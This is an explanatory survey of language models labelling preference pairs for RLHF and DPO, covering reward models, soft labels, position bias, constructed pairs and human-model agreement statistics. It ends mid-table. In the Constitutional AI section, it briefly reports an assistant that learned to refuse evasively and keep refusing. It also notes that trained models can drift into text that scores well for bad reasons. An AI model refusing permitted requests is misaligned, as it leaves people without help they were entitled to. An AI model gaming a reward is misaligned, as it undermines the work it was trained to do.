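# Language models as annotators of preference data: reliability, bias and correlated pairs

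## Preference pairs and how models are trained on them

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Some papers call them the winning and losing responses. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs and use them to adjust how a model answers. The model being adjusted is called the trained model. People originally marked the pairs, but now another language model, called the annotator model, often does it.

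Preference pairs are used late in training. Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. At that stage the network continues text rather than answering questions. For example, Lambert (2025) shows in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes a sentence about the American president in 2006, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers teaches the model to reply in a question-and-answer format. It works less well for qualities that have no single right answer, such as tone or how cautious to be. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in a survey for statisticians, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it much easier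 to compare two answers of this kind than to write an ideal one.

The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of responses from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The rejected response, from Flan-T5-XXL, is only the name Jacob Zuma. The chosen response, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update", adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source.

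Zuma left office in 2018, so the rejected response is out of date, and that may be the only reason the annotator rejected it. But the chosen response is also much longer, and it is a full sentence that includes a hedge and advice. The dataset stores the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice, but not which of these differences led to that choice.

### From marks to rewards

To train on such marks, developers need a rule that connects them to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

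$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. Suppose the answer naming Ramaphosa has a reward of 3 and the answer naming Zuma has a reward of 1. The difference is 2, and $\sigma(2) = 1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, so the model predicts that the answer naming Ramaphosa will be chosen in about 88 of 100 comparisons. Rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. We can therefore learn from comparisons how far apart the rewards of two responses are, but not whether both responses are good or both are poor.

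A probability is more suitable than a verdict because two careful people can label the same pair differently without either being wrong. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats each human label as a random draw from a population's preferences, and allows for tired or inattentive annotators who label some pairs by coin flip. If a fifth of the labels in the example were coin flips, the Ramaphosa answer would win about 80 comparisons in 100 instead of 88, and the corresponding reward difference would be about 1.4 instead of 2. Random labels like these shrink the measured difference without changing its direction, but an annotator with a consistent bias, such as towards long answers, can reverse it.

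### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A reward model is a network that estimates $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build one by replacing the next-token prediction layer of a pretrained language model with a small layer that outputs a single number for the whole response. They run this network on both responses in each pair and adjust it to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. According to Lambert, developers most commonly train for a single pass over the data, since further passes risk overfitting.

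In the survey, Liu and colleagues work through a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of text features. Fitting the reward then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Features that both responses share drop out, while any feature that differs can gain weight, whether or not the annotator cared about it. The responses in the South African pair differ in accuracy, length and hedging, so that pair alone can't determine how much weight each feature should get. That requires other pairs, such as one in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one.

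With the reward model in hand, developers turn to reinforcement learning. The trained model writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scores are trustworthy only for text resembling the pairs behind them, and a model that chases them too hard drifts into text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the trained model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

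$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the trained model $\pi_\theta$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. When people provide the labels, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It requires several networks at once and a lot of text generation during training.

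### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can reach the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the model that maximizes the expression above has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

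The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also works in reverse, and solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses, the Bradley-Terry model uses only their difference, and so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the trained model and the reference model, which developers can fit directly to stored pairs:

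$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The symbols are these:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.
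- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to the complete response $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same quantity for the reference model, which stays fixed. Where no fine-tuned model is available to serve as reference, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.
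- $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in log-probability, from the reference model to the trained model, of the chosen and the rejected response.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that governs how strongly the objective holds the trained model to the reference model. Their default is 0.1, though they used 0.5 for summarization.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, and $\log$ the natural logarithm.

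Invented numbers for the South African pair illustrate how the loss works. Log-probabilities are negative, and longer texts generally have lower ones because each additional token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −60 | −8 |
| Log-probability under the trained model | −56 | −9 |
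| Change from the reference model | +4 | −1 |

The loss depends only on the changes, so it does not matter that the long chosen response is still far less probable than the two-word rejected one. Multiplying the changes by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.4 and −0.1, a margin of 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. Training has lowered the loss from $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, its value before the first training step, when the trained model and the reference model were identical and the margin was zero.

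The loss can be the same even when the chosen response becomes less probable during training. If the trained model's log-probabilities are −62 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one, the changes are −2 and −7. The margin after multiplication by $\beta$ is again 0.5, and the loss is again 0.47. Lambert says that in DPO-type training both responses often lose probability, with the rejected one losing more. The drop in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement.

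Each gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by a weight that starts at one half, drops to 0.38 in the table's example, and approaches one for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues also tested a simpler method that raised one probability and lowered the other without this weight, and it produced summaries made up largely of the word "when".

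The label determines only which text is treated as chosen and which as rejected, so the annotator's reason for it does not enter the calculation. Swapping the two texts in the table raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.97. An annotator who picked the Ramaphosa answer for its accuracy and one who picked it for its length would produce the same loss and the same update, which would favour the correct name together with the hedge, the advice and the extra words. Across many pairs, the effects of incidental differences such as length cancel if they appear equally often in chosen and rejected answers, but the model learns them too if they usually appear in the chosen ones.

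An ordinary pair also does not record how much better the chosen response is, so a trivial improvement and a vast one get the same label. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness identified in earlier work: when preferences are nearly unanimous, DPO can overfit the pairs and in effect disregard the pull towards the reference model. This can happen because the loss keeps falling as the margin widens and never reaches zero.

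Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references in about 61 percent of comparisons, and PPO's in 57 percent. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert reports that several later studies found DPO and related methods slightly worse than reinforcement learning. He still recommends that most practitioners start with them, because they are simple and because the data often matter far more than the algorithm.

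### From human labels to model labels

Good human labels are expensive and slow to collect, and a developer who changes the objective needs new ones. An annotator model can label many pairs at little extra cost each. These advantages explain much of the shift from human to model annotators, but the work that began it also had other aims.

AI feedback in this sense originates with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the developer Anthropic. The company had earlier trained an assistant on crowdworkers' judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to refuse and keep refusing. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains its objections. They also wanted to state its goals in a short list that anyone could read, revise those goals without a new round of labelling,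 and explore how AI systems might help supervise other AI systems as these grow more capable.

The researchers had their assistant write two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, most of which were designed to provoke harmful answers. A second model then judged which response was better according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and the probabilities it assigned to the two options became the label. The researchers combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data, and followed the remaining steps of RLHF unchanged. People wrote the principles and supplied the helpfulness labels, but they did not label any responses for harmfulness.

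In the final comparison, crowdworkers judged the new assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. This is limited evidence for model labels, because the two assistants had learned from different instructions as well as from different labellers. The older human labels came from a period when the instructions asked only for the more harmless reply, while crowdworkers in the final comparison had instructions to prefer replies that were not evasive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) later compared the two kinds of label in summarization and in helpful and harmless dialogue, and reported comparable performance.

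### Who labels the pair, and where its responses come from

The labeller affects the DPO loss only through the sign of the margin. Xia and colleagues write the human label as $Z$, equal to 1 if the first response wins and 0 if the second does, and multiply the margin by $2Z-1$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. For an annotator model, they replace $Z$ with the model's label $\hat{Z}$ and change nothing else. Replacing people with a model therefore changes training only through the pairs on which $\hat{Z}$ and $Z$ differ, and the harm depends on whether those disagreements are random or systematic.

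A developer also has to choose the two texts, and practice varies more here. Bai and colleagues drew both responses from a single model, while the PRISM pair contains answers from two different models. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, according to Lambert, the developers took every chosen response from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected response from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. In all these cases, each response was generated independently of the other. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that this is usual whether people or models do the labelling, and propose making one response by editing the other, which yields a correlated pair.

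A developer can in principle decide how to make pairs independently of who labels them. People can label edited pairs, for example, and a model can label pairs of unrelated responses. In practice, the way a pair is made sometimes determines its label. In the Qwen pairs, the larger model's response is the chosen one by design, and in the edited pairs of Jiang and colleagues, the improved version is.

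## How a language model produces a preference label

A language model outputs text one token at a time, so developers need a procedure to turn its output into a preference label, which is a choice between two responses. Liu and colleagues describe this procedure in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first response with a proxy, the probability that the annotator model prefers it.

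In most procedures, developers collect prompts, sample responses, and show both to the annotator model with instructions. They then extract a verdict, combine verdicts if there are several, and drop pairs without a usable label. Some procedures skip the verdict and take the label from the probabilities that models assign to the responses, or from how the developers made the pair.

### Collecting prompts and responses

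*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) built a pipeline around GPT-4 that many later pipelines adapt. It took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including conversations users had shared from ChatGPT and questions that test for common falsehoods. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B, answered each prompt. Each model also received a randomly drawn principle, such as one about honesty, to make the responses more varied.

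If one family of models wrote all the good responses, its style would identify the chosen response regardless of content, and a model trained on the labels could learn to prefer that style. Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same family, such as LLaMA2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that the same style would appear in both strong and weak responses.

### Comparing two responses

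In a direct comparison, the annotator model reads both responses and picks one. Lee and colleagues used a prompt with instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". A program can find the model's choice in its reply if the reply has a predictable format. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) includes a comparison prompt that requires a decision and an explanation on each of five aspects, with each decision inside a tag that names the aspect. A reply without the tags is invalid, and the developer has to query the model again or drop the pair.

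Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probabilities that the annotator model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, then rescaling them to add up to one. If the model gives 0.56 to "1" and 0.24 to "2", the first response gets 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. A probability used in this way is called a soft label. The calculation always produces a label, so it can hide a failure to answer. Probabilities of 0.0056 and 0.0024 also give 0.7, although the model would almost certainly have written something else.

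Annotator models also tend to favour a response because of its place in the prompt, and Lee and colleagues found this position bias especially in smaller models. They therefore queried the model twice for each pair, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. If response A gets a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, a slight preference for A. A single query would have favoured whichever response came first. Averaging removes the effect of position completely only if coming first raises A's probability by as much as coming second lowers it.

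To train a reward model on a soft label $p$, Lee and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which for a reward difference $d$ between the two responses is

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

This loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$. A label of 0.55 therefore pulls the reward difference $d$ towards 0.20, whereas the 0.7 from a single order would have pulled it towards 0.85. With a hard label, where $p$ is 1, no finite difference minimises the loss.

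Bai and colleagues added a written principle to the comparison, drawn at random from a set of 16 for each pair. One is an instruction to choose the less harmful response and to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Because each pair is judged under a single principle, the influence of the different principles averages out only over the whole dataset. Bai and colleagues judged the resulting reward model more robust than one based on a single principle. They also found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They suspected the reason was that the model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options given a probability of 0.7 are right about 70 percent of the time.

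Asking the annotator model to reason before it answers complicates the use of soft labels. Lee and colleagues first requested an explanation, then appended it to the prompt and read the two token probabilities as before. In summarization, this raised agreement with human labels from 76.1 to 77.5 percent. Adding eight worked examples to detailed instructions, however, lowered agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. Bai and colleagues found that the model usually states its choice in the explanation, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1. They limited these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 because the trained model otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. A probability of 0.98 thus became 0.6, which lowers the target for the reward difference from 3.9 to 0.4. Nearly every pair therefore got what was in effect a yes-or-no label with the same modest confidence.

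### Scoring each response

An annotator model can also score each response, and the response with the higher score becomes the chosen one. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt described what each rating meant and required a rationale. Averaging the four ratings gives a single score.

Two responses with different strengths can have the same average score. Ratings of 5, 3, 4 and 4 average 4, as do four ratings of 4, so neither response can be labeled as the chosen one in that pair. Four responses form six pairs, so the UltraFeedback prompts could yield about 384,000 pairs. The reported total is 340,025, presumably because tied responses yield no pair.

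GPT-4 gave each UltraFeedback response its own ratings, but it read all four responses in a single prompt, so the ratings are not independent. Cui and colleagues did this to keep the standard constant. They also had GPT-4 give each response an overall score in a separate query, then trained one reward model on the aspect ratings and another on the overall scores. On a set of human comparisons of answers to questions, the first model picked the human choice 65.2 percent of the time and the second 62.0 percent. They offered two explanations for the difference, the finer ratings and the joint reading, but the comparison cannot separate their effects because it changed both.

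In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the annotation format more directly, and their results count against joint reading. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score four responses to each prompt from 0 to 9 under six formats. They built preference pairs from the scores and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, keeping the prompts and the number of pairs fixed across formats. Before DPO, the model averaged 34.03 over five benchmarks of chat, reasoning, coding and mathematics.

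| Responses in each query | What the prompt added | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing | 43.45 |
| Two | Nothing | 41.47 |
| Two | A general scoring guide | 41.30 |
| Two | A request for pros and cons before the scores | 41.75 |
| Two | The guide and the request for pros and cons | 41.23 |
| Two | Questions written for the particular prompt, with explanations | 40.33 |

Scoring alone, the simplest format, did best, and the most elaborate format did worst. Scoring alone also did best when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the annotator (43.42, against 41.90 for the best format with two responses) and when the prompts came from UltraFeedback (42.66 against 41.93). The last gap is small, and He and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated training runs. Every format improved the trained model by at least 6 points, so training on labels from any format matters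 more than the choice of format.

He and colleagues suggest that two responses overload the annotator model's context. Position bias is a less likely explanation, since they averaged the scores over both orders. They conclude that developers should replace pairwise comparison, but their experiment shows only that scoring a response alone beats scoring it beside another. Their two-response formats also asked for a score for each response, so they did not test the bare choice between "1" and "2" that Lee and colleagues used.

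*AIR* also tests ways to read off the score. Taking the single most probable score beat averaging five sampled scores by 1.9 points and weighting each possible score by its probability by 1.4 points. This does not necessarily conflict with the success of soft labels in the work of Bai and colleagues, who used the probabilities in the training loss. *AIR* used scores only to select and order the responses, and DPO then received an ordinary hard label. Whole-number scores often tie (differences of 0 and 1 were the most common). Averaging and weighting give fractional scores, which turn many ties into pairs with a barely meaningful winner, and that may be part of why they did worse.

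The same researchers compared Llama with a dedicated reward model. On RewardBench, which measures how often a labeller picks the better response in human-verified pairs, the reward model scored 94.3 and Llama scored 84.0. But the model trained on Llama's labels was better by 1.4 points on average. Accuracy on such a benchmark therefore does not reliably predict which annotator model will produce the most useful data.

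### Reading labels from probabilities

A model can supply a label without any question about which response is better. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, score a response by the log-density ratio of two models, one of which is better aligned with human preferences than the other:

$$s(y) = \log \pi_{\text{better}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{other}}(y \mid x)$$

Each response's score is the log of the ratio of its two probabilities, which equals the better-aligned model's log-probability minus the other model's. The response with the higher score becomes the chosen one. If the trained model in the earlier South African example is the better-aligned model and the reference model is the other, the Ramaphosa answer scores +4 and the two-word answer scores −1, so the Ramaphosa answer is chosen. The two-word answer would have had a much higher score if raw probability were used. Subtracting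 the second model's log-probability largely removes the advantage of being short or predictable, leaving the effect of whatever made the first model better aligned.

The formula generalizes the reward implied by DPO, which compares a trained model with its own reference model. Xu and colleagues found that this pairing was often not the best. In models that had gone through several rounds of DPO, dividing by the original base model's probability gave better labels than dividing by that of the model from the previous round. Across 221 pairs of models from the Llama and Mistral families, accuracy on RewardBench rose with the difference in alignment between the paired models, and was around 50 percent, or chance level, when the difference was near zero. With separate instructions for safety, reasoning and chat prompts, a pair of 7-billion-parameter Mistral models reached 82.6 on RewardBench.

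Developers need access to the probabilities to use this method, so it suits openly available models. It requires no new human labels, but it does need a model that is already well aligned, and such models were generally aligned using earlier preference data.

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) label preference pairs with the same model they are training. They start with 2,000 labelled pairs, train the model on these with DPO, and use the resulting model to generate two responses to each of several thousand new prompts. For each response, they calculate the change in log-probability from the initial model to the current one. They label the response with the larger change as chosen, and the gap between the two changes indicates how confident the model is in the label. They then train the model on the new pairs and repeat the process with further prompts.

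The model may reinforce its own mistakes, so Kim and colleagues find the pairs with the lowest confidence and shift part of each label to the other response, giving these pairs soft labels. To judge confidence, they exaggerate the difference between the current model and its reference model to approximate a more strongly aligned model. This makes the check less dependent on the model that produced the labels, but the approximation is still extrapolated from that model.

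Kim and colleagues report that the procedure roughly doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate, from 7.58 to 15.39 percent. This is the share of comparisons the model wins according to an automatic judge, statistically adjusted for response length. They describe the 2,000 starting labels as human-annotated, but the labels came with UltraFeedback, so GPT-4 had supplied them. The experiment therefore shows how far a small set of model labels can spread.

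### Fixing the label when making the pair

Developers can also arrange in advance for one response to be better, for example by editing a response to improve it. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses opposed prompts. It gives the same model the same conversation twice, once with a note asking for a harmless reply and once with a note asking for a harmful one, and marks the reply to the harmless prompt as chosen without checking either reply. The two prompts should be worded as similarly as possible so that the replies differ only in harmfulness.

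One argument against asking a model to choose between two responses to the same prompt is that they are often equally good or bad. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Both responses go along with it, but the annotator model still gives one of them a preference score of 0.577. When the responses came from opposed prompts instead, one warned against the claim and the other encouraged it, which leaves little doubt about the label.

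Human raters compared the resulting assistants with ones trained on an annotator model's comparisons, using a scale on which the two scores add up to 9. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, the assistants trained using opposed prompts scored higher, by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 4.71 to 4.29 and 4.51 to 4.49. Most of the advantage therefore came from the small model's weakness as an annotator, and the advantage may be even smaller with the much stronger annotators now available.

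A simpler method, used for the Qwen pairs described earlier, is to have a larger and a smaller model of the same family write the two responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that such pairs can work even when both responses are mediocre. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on pairs whose chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 points higher than one trained on the Tülu 3 preference data, whose chosen responses came from much stronger models.

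The label is wrong whenever the smaller model happens to give the better answer. A subtler problem is that the same two models write every pair. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature of style then predicts the label. If the larger model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a classifier that looks only at this feature is right with probability

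$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its responses and the smaller one in 30 percent, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75 percent of the time. More data does not help, because the difference in formatting is the same in every batch. The trained model can lower its loss by learning to favor bullet points instead of quality.

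In experiments by Curci and colleagues, training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, with responses from many models and verdicts from an annotator model, raised its average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training it on pairs from two fixed models, labelled by model size, lowered that score by 0.14 points on average. The two kinds of data differ in both the labeller and the variety of responses. When they drew responses from more models but still labelled by size, they recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained, so lack of variety explains some of the difference. The earlier work found no loss at all, which is harder to explain because the two studies used different trained models, prompts and pairs.

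### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Recent pipelines use both pairs judged by annotator models and constructed pairs. The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) describes combining constructed Qwen pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model. Each kind improved performance on a different range of tasks, and the mixture did better overall.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) keeps UltraFeedback's four aspects but has the annotator model score each response separately, the arrangement that did best in *AIR*. The response with the higher average score becomes the chosen one. Its main change is how it selects the responses to score. Thirty models respond to each prompt, and a reward model predicts the quality of each response and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The pipeline uses these predictions to select two responses, and the annotator model scores only those. After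 each batch of labels, the pipeline retrains the reward model.

This way, the annotator model judges only two responses per prompt, compared with four in UltraFeedback and 30 if it had to find the best and worst of the whole pool. Melikidze and colleagues report that the method matches or beats fixed selection rules with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. The fixed pairing of a large and a small Qwen model needs no annotation, but in their tests it worked well only for DPO, not for training reward models.

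## The case for replacing human labels with model labels

People often disagree about preference pairs, so even a model that matched one person perfectly would disagree with others. Supporters of model labels therefore argue that the fair test is whether a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. If it does, and costs far less, a developer loses little by using it and can afford many more labels.

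Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this standard into a statistical test. They hold out each human annotator in turn and compare how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. If it beats at least half of the human annotators with this allowance, the test supports using it in place of a human annotator.

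### How much people disagree

Liu and colleagues, in their study of human annotators, cite noise rates above 20 percent in many preference datasets. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured disagreement more closely on 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and assigned two to each pair. Each annotator rated the two responses separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, picked the better one or neither.

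When picking directly, the two annotators gave the same answer on 59 percent of pairs and opposite answers on 19 percent. On the rest, only one of them had a preference. Preferences inferred from their separate ratings matched on 54 percent of pairs, so Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that direct comparison gives better data. An annotator's direct choice matched their own ratings on only 60 percent of pairs, which is about how often the two annotators agreed with each other within a single format.

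### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

These percentages are raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither of them read the responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups of annotators.

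In the invented example below, a person and an annotator model each label two sets of 100 response pairs. Each pair has one response from system A and one from system B. The two systems are equally good in the first set, and A is much better in the second.

| | Systems equally good | System A much better |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators pick A | 45 | 86 |
| Both annotators pick B | 45 | 4 |
| They differ (5 pairs each way) | 10 | 10 |
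| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 83.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.39 |

In the second set, each annotator picks A 91 times, so chance agreement is 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.836. A program that always picked A would agree with the person on 91 pairs, one more than the annotator model does, but its kappa would be zero. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes this effect in comparisons where one model wins most of the time. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the annotators' kappa was 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for choices derived from ratings.

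### How closely models match people

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared annotator models with human annotators while building a Chinese preference dataset. They sampled 300 prompts, each with two responses from different models, and had three PhD students label the pairs independently. GPT-4 and five open models also labelled each pair in both response orders.

Pairs of students agreed on 77 to 80 percent of items, with an average of 78, while the models agreed with one another on 90 to 96 percent. Agreement between a student and a model ranged from 74 to 90 percent and averaged 83. That average is higher than the one between students, which is the result supporters of model labels hope for. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found more agreement among models than among people. In their data, model labels correlated moderately with people's choice of the better response but agreed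 poorly with people's judgments of how much better it was.

Stricter instructions and newer models can both bring a model's labels closer to those of human experts. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether each of 43 suggested website improvements was useful, and compared its answers with the majority vote of three experts. Kappa was 0.40, partly because the model approved too many suggestions. Telling it to be very harsh raised kappa to 0.48, and replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.591. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.724, which Chowdhury and colleagues treat as the ceiling.

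The 0.724 ceiling is uncertain, partly because it appears to describe labels given after discussion. The experts first labelled the suggestions independently, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.38. They then debated their disagreements and changed nine labels, which raised kappa to 0.72. Preference annotators normally work alone, so 0.38 is the closer comparison for them. The sample is also small and consists of yes-or-no ratings rather than preference pairs.

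Comparing the model with a majority vote can bias the result in the model's favor. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that model judges agreed with the human majority more than pairs of people agreed with each other, but cautions that the two figures are not symmetric. Suppose that three people each give the right label 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them agree on 68 percent of items. Their majority vote is right on about 90 percent, so a fourth person of the same ability agrees with it on 74 percent. The fourth person looks better than the others only because a majority vote contains less noise than one person's labels.

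Other studies compare models' judgments with people's. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers whether responses break a rule in a rubric, *DeepSurvey* (2026) covers the quality of automatically written literature surveys, and *NormasTCU* (2026) covers the relevance of Portuguese-language documents to search queries.

| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and person |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
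| *DeepSurvey* | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| *NormasTCU* | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.32 to 0.53 |

The models come close to the human level on the first two tasks and fall well short on the third. Agreement can be higher when the answers are factual. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports kappas of 0.82 to 0.88 between GPT-5.6 Sol and human graders who sorted answers into three categories. But checking a fact is easier than choosing between two acceptable replies, so these results may not hold for preference pairs.

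In *AltRA-Test*, the broadest test so far, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the model's label, and compare agreement before and after. They repeat this with resampled items to allow for chance. A model passes if they can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement by less than a tenth. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35.3 percent. With the best of several prompting methods for each combination, the figure was 47.3 percent. The result depended mainly on the dataset. For example, every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about loneliness.

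In MultiPref, one of the datasets of preferences between model responses, Krippendorff's alpha for the human annotators was only 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. The test allows a drop of about 0.07 for this dataset, because its margin grows with human disagreement. Low human agreement therefore makes replacement easier to justify but a pass less informative. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, as it was for most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

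### What happened when models trained on the labels

Agreement matters to a developer only if it leads to a good trained model. In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2 models. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the large PaLM 2 model. They used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model by reinforcement learning. Human raters compared the trained models' responses with each other and with those of a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives win rates, with estimates for responses of equal length in brackets.

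| Comparison | Summarization | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels against baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
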